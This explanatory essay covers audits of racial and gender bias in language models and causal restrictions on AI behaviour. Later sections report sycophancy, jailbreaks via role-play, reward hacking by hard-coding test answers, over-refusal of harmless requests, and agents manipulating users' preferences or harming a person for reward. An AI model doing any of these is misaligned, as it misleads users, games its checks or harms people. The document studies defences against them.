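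People may also agree on a rule with familiar cases in mind and then find that it fails in new ones. They could adopt the majority's comparison because they want to protect gay employees, and then discover that it doesn't protect bisexual ones. They would then have to either change the comparison or add sexual orientation to the list of forbidden influences.

Agreement on what to hold fixed doesn't make a comparison morally right. If everyone in the 1950s had agreed to hold conformity to gender roles fixed, auditors would have compared a woman who wanted to be a mechanic with a man who wanted to be a secretary, and correctly found that the employer rejected both.

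## What tests on language models show

Auditors can change one word in a job application, leave the rest of the file the same, and run a language model on it again, a test they could never perform on an employer. This might seem to remove the philosophical problem, because a file has no childhood or career that a change of race would have altered.

An auditor testing whether an applicant's race affects a model's decision has to choose what to change. The auditor can edit the text, for example by replacing the name Greg with Jamal, but the model may not take the new name as a sign that the applicant is Black. Researchers with access to the model's inner workings can also leave the text alone and edit the numbers that represent the applicant's apparent race. The two methods can have different effects on the same decision.

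### Four cues for the same group

Most audits of language models use a single cue, usually a name, to stand for a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They gave 14.8 million prompts to three models, LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether the way they were treated is illegal. They chose questions whose correct answers don't depend on the user's race or gender.

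Some prompts began with a note giving the user's first name, and others with a note stating, for example, that the user was a Black male. Others began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group. For race, the researchers also translated the requests into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked the translations.

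Suppose a model tells users with a certain symptom to see a doctor 60% of the time, and 70% of the time when a note gives the user's name as Tyrone. The name has shifted the response to that prompt by ten percentage points. Tonneau and colleagues calculated such shifts for every prompt and used correlations to check whether two cues shifted the same prompts in the same way. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of shifts match perfectly, apart from their overall size, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

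| What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Same group, name and explicit statement | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversation and other cues | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different cues overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

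The name lists produced similar results even though they had few names in common, so an auditor who finds an effect with one list can expect to find it with another. But the kind of cue affected the pattern of responses more than the group it indicated did.

### One change or several

These results bear on causal consistency. A name, a dialect and an explicit statement would all shift a model's advice in the same way if "the user is Black" were a good summary of these cues.

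The correlations are an imperfect test of this. They compare prompts with a cue to prompts without one, whereas a counterfactual rule compares Black users with White ones. Every name adds a line to the prompt, whatever race it suggests, and the extra line may account for part of the 0.98. Correlations are also unaffected by uniform differences. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 more to every user with a White-sounding name, the correlation between the groups would still be 1.

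Tonneau and colleagues ran a more direct test by measuring the gap between Black and White users under each cue, for all nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one cue produced a higher figure for Black users and another a higher figure for White users, and the margins of error did not overlap. In the hiring example, all three ways of leaving category 1 raised the score, but in these models changing the cue can reverse the direction of the effect. In 32.4% of cases, an audit that used only one cue would have found a different direction for the racial gap than the majority of cues did.

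Dialect complicates the comparison because the researchers had no distinctively White dialect to set against African American Vernacular English. They used the unmarked prompts as the White version instead. LLaMA and OLMo2 usually assumed that the writer of an unmarked prompt was White, but GPT-5.2 usually didn't guess. The reversals don't depend on this choice, since they also occurred in eight of nine combinations for gender, where the researchers didn't use dialect.

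With so many prompts, even a small reversal can be statistically reliable. Gaps between Black-sounding and White-sounding names were mostly close to zero. Someone who wanted only approximate consistency might therefore accept race as a summary of the cues for some tasks. The number of such tasks depends on how large a difference they would tolerate.

### A response without an inference

A cue can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't connect it with race. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts again and asked them to guess the user's race. When a note said that the user was Black, LLaMA and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" more than 99% of the time and OLMo2 65% of the time. For prompts in African American Vernacular English, LLaMA guessed "Black" only 14.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7%. When the cue was earlier conversations with Black users, every model guessed "Black"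 less than 2% of the time.

OLMo2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Its figures for prompts in the dialect were 4% higher, 8% higher or 8% lower than for the unmarked prompts, depending on the task. The dialect therefore doesn't seem to act as a signal of race for OLMo2 in Weinberger's sense. The case is closer to Singh and Wodak's example of Mary, whom an employer rejects for her religion without knowing her race.

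The models' guesses were nevertheless better predictors of their advice than the race the researchers had intended to indicate. For GPT-5.2, a guess of "Black" rather than "White" was associated with a recommended salary $1,239 higher, while the intended race made a difference of $238, which was not statistically significant. This fits the view that perceived race matters more than actual race. But the result doesn't show that the guess caused the higher figure, because the prompts that led to a guess of "Black" could differ in other ways. A model's answer to a direct question about race is also uncertain evidence of what affects its advice when nobody asks.

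A study of gender found a similar difference between the effects of wording and names. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other removed them. Across four models, the version with these features generally received plainer and less formal replies. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name produced no such effect.

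Here, too, the model may be responding to the wording and not to gender. A request that begins "Let's compose an email together" arguably differs slightly in meaning from one that begins "Compose an email". Van Koevering and Field checked whether the models were copying the style of the request and found that this explained only part of the difference. That finding doesn't show that the models inferred the writer's gender.

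### Audits that change only names

Newer models often treat different names alike. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They used 12 invented files in each field and put 40 different names on each. The models rated files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four files.

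None of the 36 preplanned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. How large a disparity this rules out depends on the format. In hiring decisions, files with Black-sounding names were shortlisted 0.2 percentage points less often than files with White-sounding names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Estimates from rankings were much less precise. Vohra and Ravikiran tested what they could detect by planting disparities of known size in the medical rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 positions from zero.

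The largest ranking disparity in the charitable-aid benchmark was only 0.067 positions. After collecting 12,000 more ranked entries for hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size for Black-sounding names. They couldn't rule it out in lending or medicine.

The models also identified obvious tests. When four files were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and every time when that was a listed option. But they also tied every set of files that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so ties don't show that a model treats race with special care.

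Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by giving the four files different qualifications and rotating the names among them. The models described it as a fairness test only 2% of the time when answering in their own words. They chose that description 70% of the time on a multiple-choice question, but they also chose it for 74% of rankings that contained no racial comparison.

This makes it harder than it looked to test the rule that changing a name must not change the score. The models always followed the rule in the obvious ranking test, but an employer rarely submits four copies of one application. The disguised rankings are more realistic, but they measure an average over many sets of files, which can hide biases that cancel out.

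This audit also used names as its only cue. Its results therefore agree with the small name gaps that Tonneau and colleagues found, but they do not show how the same models would respond to dialect.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used both names and explicit statements to indicate patients' race and sex. In their larger study, 24 configurations of 17 models assessed patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Any differences in the models' pain ratings were smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Their evidence on opioids is weaker, and a smaller study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more, with a White man receiving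 the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

Causal consistency is easy to satisfy when no way of changing a patient's apparent race has any effect. "Had the patient been Black, the pain rating would have been the same" may therefore be true of these models under either cue. When a model gives salary advice, however, different cues for race can have different effects, so a single claim about the effect of race can be a poor summary of them.

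### What else a name conveys

Even where names have an effect, it may not be due to race alone. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers what they associated with the benchmark's 30 names. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also rated Black-sounding names as lower in social status in 56% of cases, but never did so for White-sounding names, and they took 95% of the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad. When four language models rated the same names, the share of Black-sounding names rated lower in status ranged from 0% to 93% across models.

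Morla and colleagues conclude that a disparity in their benchmark is a model's response to the "whole bundle" that a name carries. They add that swapping names is not the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues defined, because it changes a sign of race rather than a variable for race in a causal model. The bundle includes social status, which spoils the measurement on the thin view of race but may be part of what the test ought to measure on the thick view.

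Morla and colleagues also found how easily an audit can produce a disparity by mistake. In an early draft, they compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and reported substantial bias. They later proved that the ratio would be about 2.25 with no bias, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. After they corrected this, a small effect remained in some of the hiring tests, where names suggesting white men received the lowest scores. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was at most 2.7 points out of 100.

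### Telling a model to disregard gender

A developer could also state the forbidden influence in the prompt. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared with 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

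Hoffstedde and colleagues then told the models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name. With this instruction, the gap was 0.137 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction. Llama 3.3 70B had a significant gap only with the instruction. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

The models failed to follow the rule, but this doesn't mean that the rule was incoherent, because the researchers could detect the failure by comparing scores for résumés that differed only in the name.

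Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap. This was inevitable because the male and female versions of each prompt became identical. Removing names would not have been enough if the résumés had also mentioned a women's college. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés when a placeholder replaced the name, so the researchers excluded the model from this part of the analysis.

### Editing the model instead of the text

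Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to remove race and gender from a model's processing. They first showed that instructions against bias could stop working in more realistic prompts. With a bare request, four open models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate. When the researchers added Meta's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, the gap in one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, widened from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of six to nine points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, but also with bare requests, so their good results might not carry over to more realistic prompts.

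A language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Karvonen and Marks looked for a *direction*, a particular combination of these numbers, that distinguishes texts about one group from texts about another. They did this separately for race and gender. For race, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
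2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get the direction, u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the two groups averaged 2 and 4, the midpoint would be 3, so an activation at 4.5 would move to 3 and otherwise stay the same. The researchers applied this edit in every layer, to every word or part of a word in the input.

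After the edit, the gaps were typically below one percentage point and always below 2.5, even in the prompts where instructions had failed. This is strong evidence that the edited directions had contributed to the original gaps. The edit is an intervention in the ordinary sense, but it gives all applicants the same reading along those directions rather than turning a Black applicant into a White one. Darkness has a similar effect in the study of traffic stops, where it hides a driver's race from the police.

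The edit's side effects varied between models. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of candidates it recommended for an interview in the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Interview rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
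| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing an 11-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower one would increase the overall rate by 5.5 points. Also closing a gender gap of the same size would bring the increase to 11 points. The edit probably also changed how this model judged candidates in general.

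### Is the direction a category or a cue?

The direction is not an applicant's actual race. The researchers put different names on the same résumés, and a white man called Jamal would presumably get much the same reading as a Black man called Jamal. The direction is not simply a cue in the text either. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing the directions reduced this gap too, although the researchers had derived them from separate scenarios with names.

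This result is some of the best evidence that a model can treat different cues as signs of one thing. It suggests that names and colleges affect these models partly through a shared representation. But colleges also differ in prestige, so a direction that captured social status as well as race might give the same result.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found such mixtures in three smaller models. They trained a classifier to recognize racial groups from a model's activations, then looked for individual neurons that pointed in similar directions. One neuron linked to Black people in Llama was associated with the words "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz". Another, linked to Asian people, was associated with surnames such as Huang and Wang. The associated words also depended on how a text indicated race. In clinical notes that stated a patient's race directly, the neurons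 for Black patients were associated with words such as "African", but in notes that mentioned only a language or country, the words included "Haiti" and "Caribbean".

Reversing the influence of selected neurons changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place. The effect was weaker than the one Karvonen and Marks obtained, perhaps because the intervention changed a few neurons in the last four layers instead of a direction in every layer. The tasks and models also differed.

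A model can also represent something without using it in a decision. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When the models estimated the social status of people with these names, seven gave clearly higher estimates for elite surnames than for common ones. But when the models scored matched applicants, five showed practically no difference between the two groups, and the other three did not consistently favor elite names. The models that most strongly associated surnames with status did not reliably show the largest effects on decisions, although eight models are too few to show how the two are related in general.

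An internal direction is therefore closest to a perception of race, but nobody has fully specified its content. It consists of whatever distinguished the two sets of texts that researchers used to find it. Those texts may differ in apparent class or nationality as well as race, so a rule that forbids a model from using "its representation of race" still requires deciding what counts as race. A rule that names a particular direction and the value it must take is definite, but someone has to justify choosing that direction.

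### From files back to people

These experiments weaken the claim that a counterfactual test of discrimination must be incoherent. An auditor can swap one name for another and keep every other word, and the result is a fact about the model regardless of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can accept this and still deny that the rest of the file means the same thing under both names.

In one example from Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet assessed the same military résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. For Williams, it described skills gained in government work as transferable and recommended an interview. For Baker, it counted the mainly government and military experience as a weakness and recommended rejection. It mentioned neither race nor gender, and the researchers found no mention of either in its explanations for any of the 63 résumés on which its decision changed.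 These explanations may not reflect what drove the decisions. A better test would vary names and qualifications together, as the original résumé experiment did.

The experiments can't test counterfactuals about a person's life. The user called Tyrone is invented, so he has no career that could have gone differently. Editing a file also can't show whether the applicant in the hiring example would have had seven years of experience if they had belonged to the other category. Holland's and the thick constructionist's arguments are about counterfactuals of this kind.

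Tests on language models cannot determine which cues a rule should cover. OLMo2 gave different advice to people who wrote in African American Vernacular English, apparently without inferring that they were Black. This would violate a rule requiring the same advice regardless of dialect, but not a rule against acting on an inferred race. Auditors can check a model against either rule, but a regulator choosing between them has to decide whether people are entitled to the same advice however they phrase the question.

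## Causal restrictions on AI systems beyond social categories

Counterfactual rules about race and sex are difficult because people disagree about what race and sex are. Developers also try to keep other things from influencing an AI system, such as a user's opinion or a fictional story around a dangerous request. Deleting a sentence from a prompt doesn't require a theory of race, so rules about such sentences may be easier to state. Rules about how a system may affect its users' preferences are harder to state.

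### The same answer to any phrasing

In 2024, OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI argues that being clear with the public about this behavior matters for fairness, because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does. Techyes reports that, under one guideline, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however someone phrases a question. This is meant to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the models should push back.

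The guideline implies the counterfactual that if the user had asked the same question in different words, the factual answer would have been the same. The rest of the reply may change. According to the same report, a model should politely correct a user who makes an incorrect statement while asking something. It should therefore correct someone who asks why Sydney is the capital of Australia, but not someone who asks what the capital is, and tell both that it is Canberra.

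An auditor still has to decide what counts as a rephrasing and as a factual answer. Some of the models Tonneau and colleagues tested gave different advice to people who wrote in African American Vernacular English. The guideline forbids this only if translating a request into dialect merely rephrases it and advice about a salary or a symptom counts as a factual answer.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give rules of this kind a general form. Take two prompts, x₁ and x₂, and the model's responses to them, y₁ and y₂. A relation R picks out the pairs of prompts that the rule covers, such as prompts that mean the same but reveal different user preferences. A relation S specifies how the responses must then be related, for instance by meaning the same. The score for a pair is

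φ = −1 if R(x₁, x₂) is true and S(y₁, y₂) is false, and φ = 0 otherwise.

Developers can add the average of φ to a model's ordinary training objective. They can't train on φ alone, because a model that gave every user the same empty reply would get a perfect score.

### When training rewards a forbidden influence

A developer may forbid an influence and also reward the system for responding to it. *Response incentives*, a concept from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, help to detect such conflicts. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, which is a causal diagram that also marks the system's decision and the quantity the system is trying to maximize, its utility. A *policy* is a rule for turning what the system observes into a decision. A policy responds to a variable X if, for some value x and some background factors ε,

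D_{X=x}(ε) ≠ D(ε),

where D is the decision and the subscript means applying do(X=x). There is a response incentive on X if *every* optimal policy responds to X.

In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades and rewards the predictor for accuracy. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of the applicant's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor observes each applicant's high school and gender, but not race. To find out which variables could have a response incentive, Everitt and colleagues use two steps:

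1. Delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that can't help. An observation O can't help if it is independent of the utility given the decision and everything else the system observes.
2. Check whether the remaining diagram contains a path of arrows from X to the decision.

The arrow from gender disappears in the first step. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. Whether the incentive on race exists depends on facts the diagram omits. If every school were equally good, for example, a predictor could be accurate without using them.

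Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. A predictor that arbitrarily marked women down would also break the counterfactual rule, but the university could replace it without losing accuracy. If there is a response incentive on race, the university has to accept a less accurate predictor or change what the predictor observes.

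One suggestion is to remove the predictor's access to data on which high school a person attended. This takes away the incentive to respond to race, but it also makes information about race more valuable. Race adds nothing to the prediction when the predictor has the school, but once the school is removed, race would improve the prediction if the predictor could infer race from another input that nobody had thought to check.

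The same two steps work for a user's opinion. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer answers that agree with them, every optimal policy will respond to their opinions. The incentive can remain even if raters reward only accuracy, because opinions carry information about the truth. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. A user who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, says that the answer is B. The chance that A is right falls to

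(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%.

A model that maximizes accuracy should now switch to B, but a rule against being influenced by users' opinions requires it to stay with A, which would make it less accurate. Someone might still want the rule, because a second opinion is more useful when it is independent of the first.

Response incentives can also be desirable, as when developers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws them has to know what causes what. They also assume that intervening on race makes sense, so the theorem doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Intervening on a sentence in a prompt is more straightforward, because it only requires editing the sentence.

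### Training a model to ignore a cue

*Consistency training* uses such edits to teach a model to ignore a cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of prompts, one clean and one wrapped. The clean prompt might be a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2, with the wrapped prompt adding that the user likes one of the wrong answers. In other pairs, the clean prompt is a dangerous request that the model refuses, and the wrapped prompt is a *jailbreak*, which presents the same request in a way that gets the model to comply, for example as role-play.

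They compare two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training, which comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, first records the model's response y to the clean prompt. It then trains the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt, by minimizing

−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₍<t₎).

Here yₜ is the response's t-th token (a word or part of a word), y₍<t₎ is everything before it, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The loss is small when the model, even with the cue present, gives a high probability to the response it would have written without the cue.

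Activation consistency training, their own method, compares the model's activations instead of its responses. It minimizes the average of

‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_θ₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the stretch of text with which both prompts end. The activations are h, and θ₀ stands for the parameters before training. Irpan and colleagues tried this idea first without any training, by copying activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the wrapped one. The share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%.

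Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models less sycophantic without reducing their scores on a general knowledge test. The methods differed more on jailbreaks. In one set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first method cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two sets of tests for each measure, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded with the first method, compared with 38.1% with activation training. The model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests with the first method and 88.3% with activation training.

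Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address another problem, which is that the first method trains a model on a fixed set of responses it recorded earlier. Their version has the model respond to the wrapped prompt x̃ throughout training, while a frozen copy of the original model scores each token as if it had seen the clean prompt x:

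δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x̃) − log π_T(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x)

The model in training is π_θ and the frozen copy is π_T. If a user's hint leads π_θ to give the token "B" a probability of 60%, and π_T gives it 20% without the hint, then δ, the log of the ratio of these probabilities, is log 3, or about 1.1. Training reduces such differences on average.

Across three models, the new method reduced the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method reduced it to 11.2%. The new method also did less damage to other abilities. When trained with the older method to reduce sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. With the new method, it stayed within about seven points of its original scores.

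Han and colleagues also measure the effect of the hint itself by comparing how often a model picks the suggested wrong answer with and without the hint. If the model picks it 15% of the time with the hint and 10% without, the hint has raised the rate by only five percentage points. A counterfactual rule concerns this difference, which anyone who can run the model can measure. Because models choose their words partly at random, the rule has to require equal probabilities with and without the hint instead of identical answers on every run.

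### Consistent mistakes

A model can satisfy a consistency rule by being wrong both with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this risk on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some practiced *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task, for example by hard-coding the answers to a test. Others gave harmful advice or confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

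Activation consistency training reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points, and reduced the broader harmful behavior by 17 points. But it increased sycophancy by an average of 19 points, and sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs. The older response-based method gave similar results for the first two problems and raised sycophancy by 10 points, although that increase was not statistically significant.

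These results look like the opposite of Irpan and colleagues' findings on sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier experiments used models that usually behaved well on clean prompts, so consistency training reinforced good answers. Their own models were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts. In a comparison of Llama models, methods that trained a model on its own responses raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base versions but had almost no net effect in versions already trained on human feedback.

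Irpan and colleagues warned that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they removed pairs in which the clean response was bad. The counterfactual rule is clear in these experiments, but it doesn't require the answer to be right, so a developer needs some other standard for good answers.

Training a model to follow a rule can also change behavior the rule doesn't cover. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Gemma-3-27B from sounding distressed when users repeatedly rejected its answers. Training it to respond as calmly as it would without the rejections reduced its average frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 10. The same training raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure,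 even when it should refuse.

Training sometimes improved behavior it did not target. Training the same model on jailbreaks cut the influence of users' wrong suggestions by more than half, although it left the success rate of jailbreaks almost unchanged, at 51%. A developer who has specified one counterfactual exactly still has to test the model on many others.

### Who decides that a cue is irrelevant?

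People choose which cues consistency training removes. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to select the clean prompts, the ways of wrapping them and the filters for bad responses. One of their wrapped prompts says "A math expert usually answers (B)" before asking for 2 + 2. A model can safely ignore the expert's usual answer there, but on a problem it can't solve, that answer is good evidence and ignoring it would be a mistake.

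The story around a request can also matter. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user asks for a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim into revealing bank details. Without the story, the prompt is a direct request for a phishing script. A model trained with their method refused both prompts. Han and colleagues count this as a success, since a scammer could use the dialogue. A screenwriter might reply that the film is the purpose of the request. Whether the two prompts should get the same response depends on how much the scene would help a scammer and how much the refusal would hinder honest writers.

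The training loss doesn't determine which cues are irrelevant. Han and colleagues use the same loss for the opposite purpose, to make a model behave as if it had read something that isn't in the prompt. The frozen copy is given a warning that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The model in training is given only a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, and learns to mention the danger anyway. Researchers decide whether the model should ignore the extra text or take it into account when they choose which of the two prompts to treat as the standard.

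The question is harder when the cue concerns the user. To test for bias, Pres and colleagues propose changing what a conversation reveals about a user's background while keeping the query and everything else relevant to the task the same. Different auditors can apply this test differently to the same case, as they can with a rule that holds fixed "everything an employer may fairly consider". Age, for instance, shouldn't affect an explanation of compound interest, but it should affect advice about when to retire.

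Pres and colleagues also describe cases where a user's group *should* change the response, because the user wants answers that fit that group's values. They require the user to provide this information or consent to its use, and say a model should not infer it from protected attributes. They think developers will often find it easier to say how two responses should relate than to write the correct response, and suggest that language models could judge many such pairs. That seems right when the pair consists of two paraphrases. When people disagree about what is relevant, the model's judgments must favor one side, and its developers are responsible for which one.

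### Restricting how an agent earns its reward

Other rules concern how an AI system affects people rather than what affects the system. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" among the Model Spec's rules. A system can also manipulate people without being asked, if doing so earns it more reward.

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may earn more reward by making its users more predictable. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when it could change its expected reward by influencing that variable. A causal diagram allows such an incentive when it has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the variable to the agent's reward.

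One response is to penalize bad influence, but that requires someone to specify which political opinions or tastes users ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive. They call part of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The rest is *robust*. Their *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Let a be an action, ā a default action, and Z(a) the delicate state that would follow from a. An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximizes

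R(a, Z(a)),

while the restricted agent maximizes

R(a, Z(ā)).

The second expression is a nested counterfactual like S(0, E(1)) in the hiring example. It gives the reward the action would earn if the user's preferences were what they would have been after the default action.

Suppose a recommender can show sensational or useful content, with useful content as the default. Sensational content earns 1 through its quality and 5 by shifting users' preferences. Useful content earns 4 through its quality and doesn't shift preferences.

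| Content | Reward from quality | Reward from shifting preferences | Ordinary agent's total | Restricted agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Useful | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The ordinary agent shows sensational content, while the restricted agent shows useful content because a shift in preferences no longer counts in favor of the action that causes it. The restricted agent does not need a penalty for changing preferences or a theory of which preferences are best.

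### Using a change and responding to it

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1. A short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the default leaves the person on the path, a restricted agent gives the short route no value and takes the long one. It may still take advantage of a change that it didn't bring about on purpose.

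If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the restricted agent takes the short route. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the short route on purpose. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. They intended this behavior, since the agent didn't use the person as a means to its goal. Someone who thinks the agent should stop and help would need a different rule.

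The example also shows the difference between two restrictions that are easy to confuse. Under a rule against sycophancy, a user's opinion may not affect the answer. A path-specific objective lets the agent respond to a user's existing preferences, as a recommender must to be useful, and removes only the reward for changing them.

### The choice of a default

In the recommender example, the default doesn't affect which content the restricted agent chooses. If the default were sensational content, both options would receive the 5 points for shifted preferences, and useful content would still win by 9 to 6. This changes if the shift pays off only when users then see sensational content:

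| Content | Reward if preferences stay as they are | Reward if preferences have shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 1 | 6 |
| Useful | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary agent still earns 6 from sensational content and 4 from useful content. If useful content is the default, the restricted agent uses the first column and chooses useful content. If sensational content is the default, it uses the second column and chooses sensational content. A company that has always shown sensational content could call this its normal practice and make it the default. Its agent would then obey the restriction while behaving exactly as before.

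Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate state. The designer can simulate what would have happened under some trustworthy policy, assume a rule for how preferences develop by themselves, or keep preferences at their present values. They consider the first the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the users and a judgment about which policy deserves trust. With any of these methods, the result must not depend on the agent's action, because that would restore the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state.

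### Later steps and side effects

Experiments can establish these effects for a single step, but generally not for longer sequences, because a variable can lie on both an allowed path and a forbidden one, a problem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl identified. Suppose a good article makes a user come back the next day, which the designers allow, and what the user reads on that visit changes their tastes, which the designers treat as delicate. Scoring the article requires the reward from a user who has come back but has the tastes they would have had after the default article, which might not have brought them back. No experiment can put the same user in both situations. The designers can calculate this reward in a simulation, where every equation is known, or estimate it for real users by making further assumptions.

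Removing a system's incentive to change users' interests doesn't stop it from changing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. They treated users' interest in each topic as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust. All three ways of setting the delicate state slowed the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

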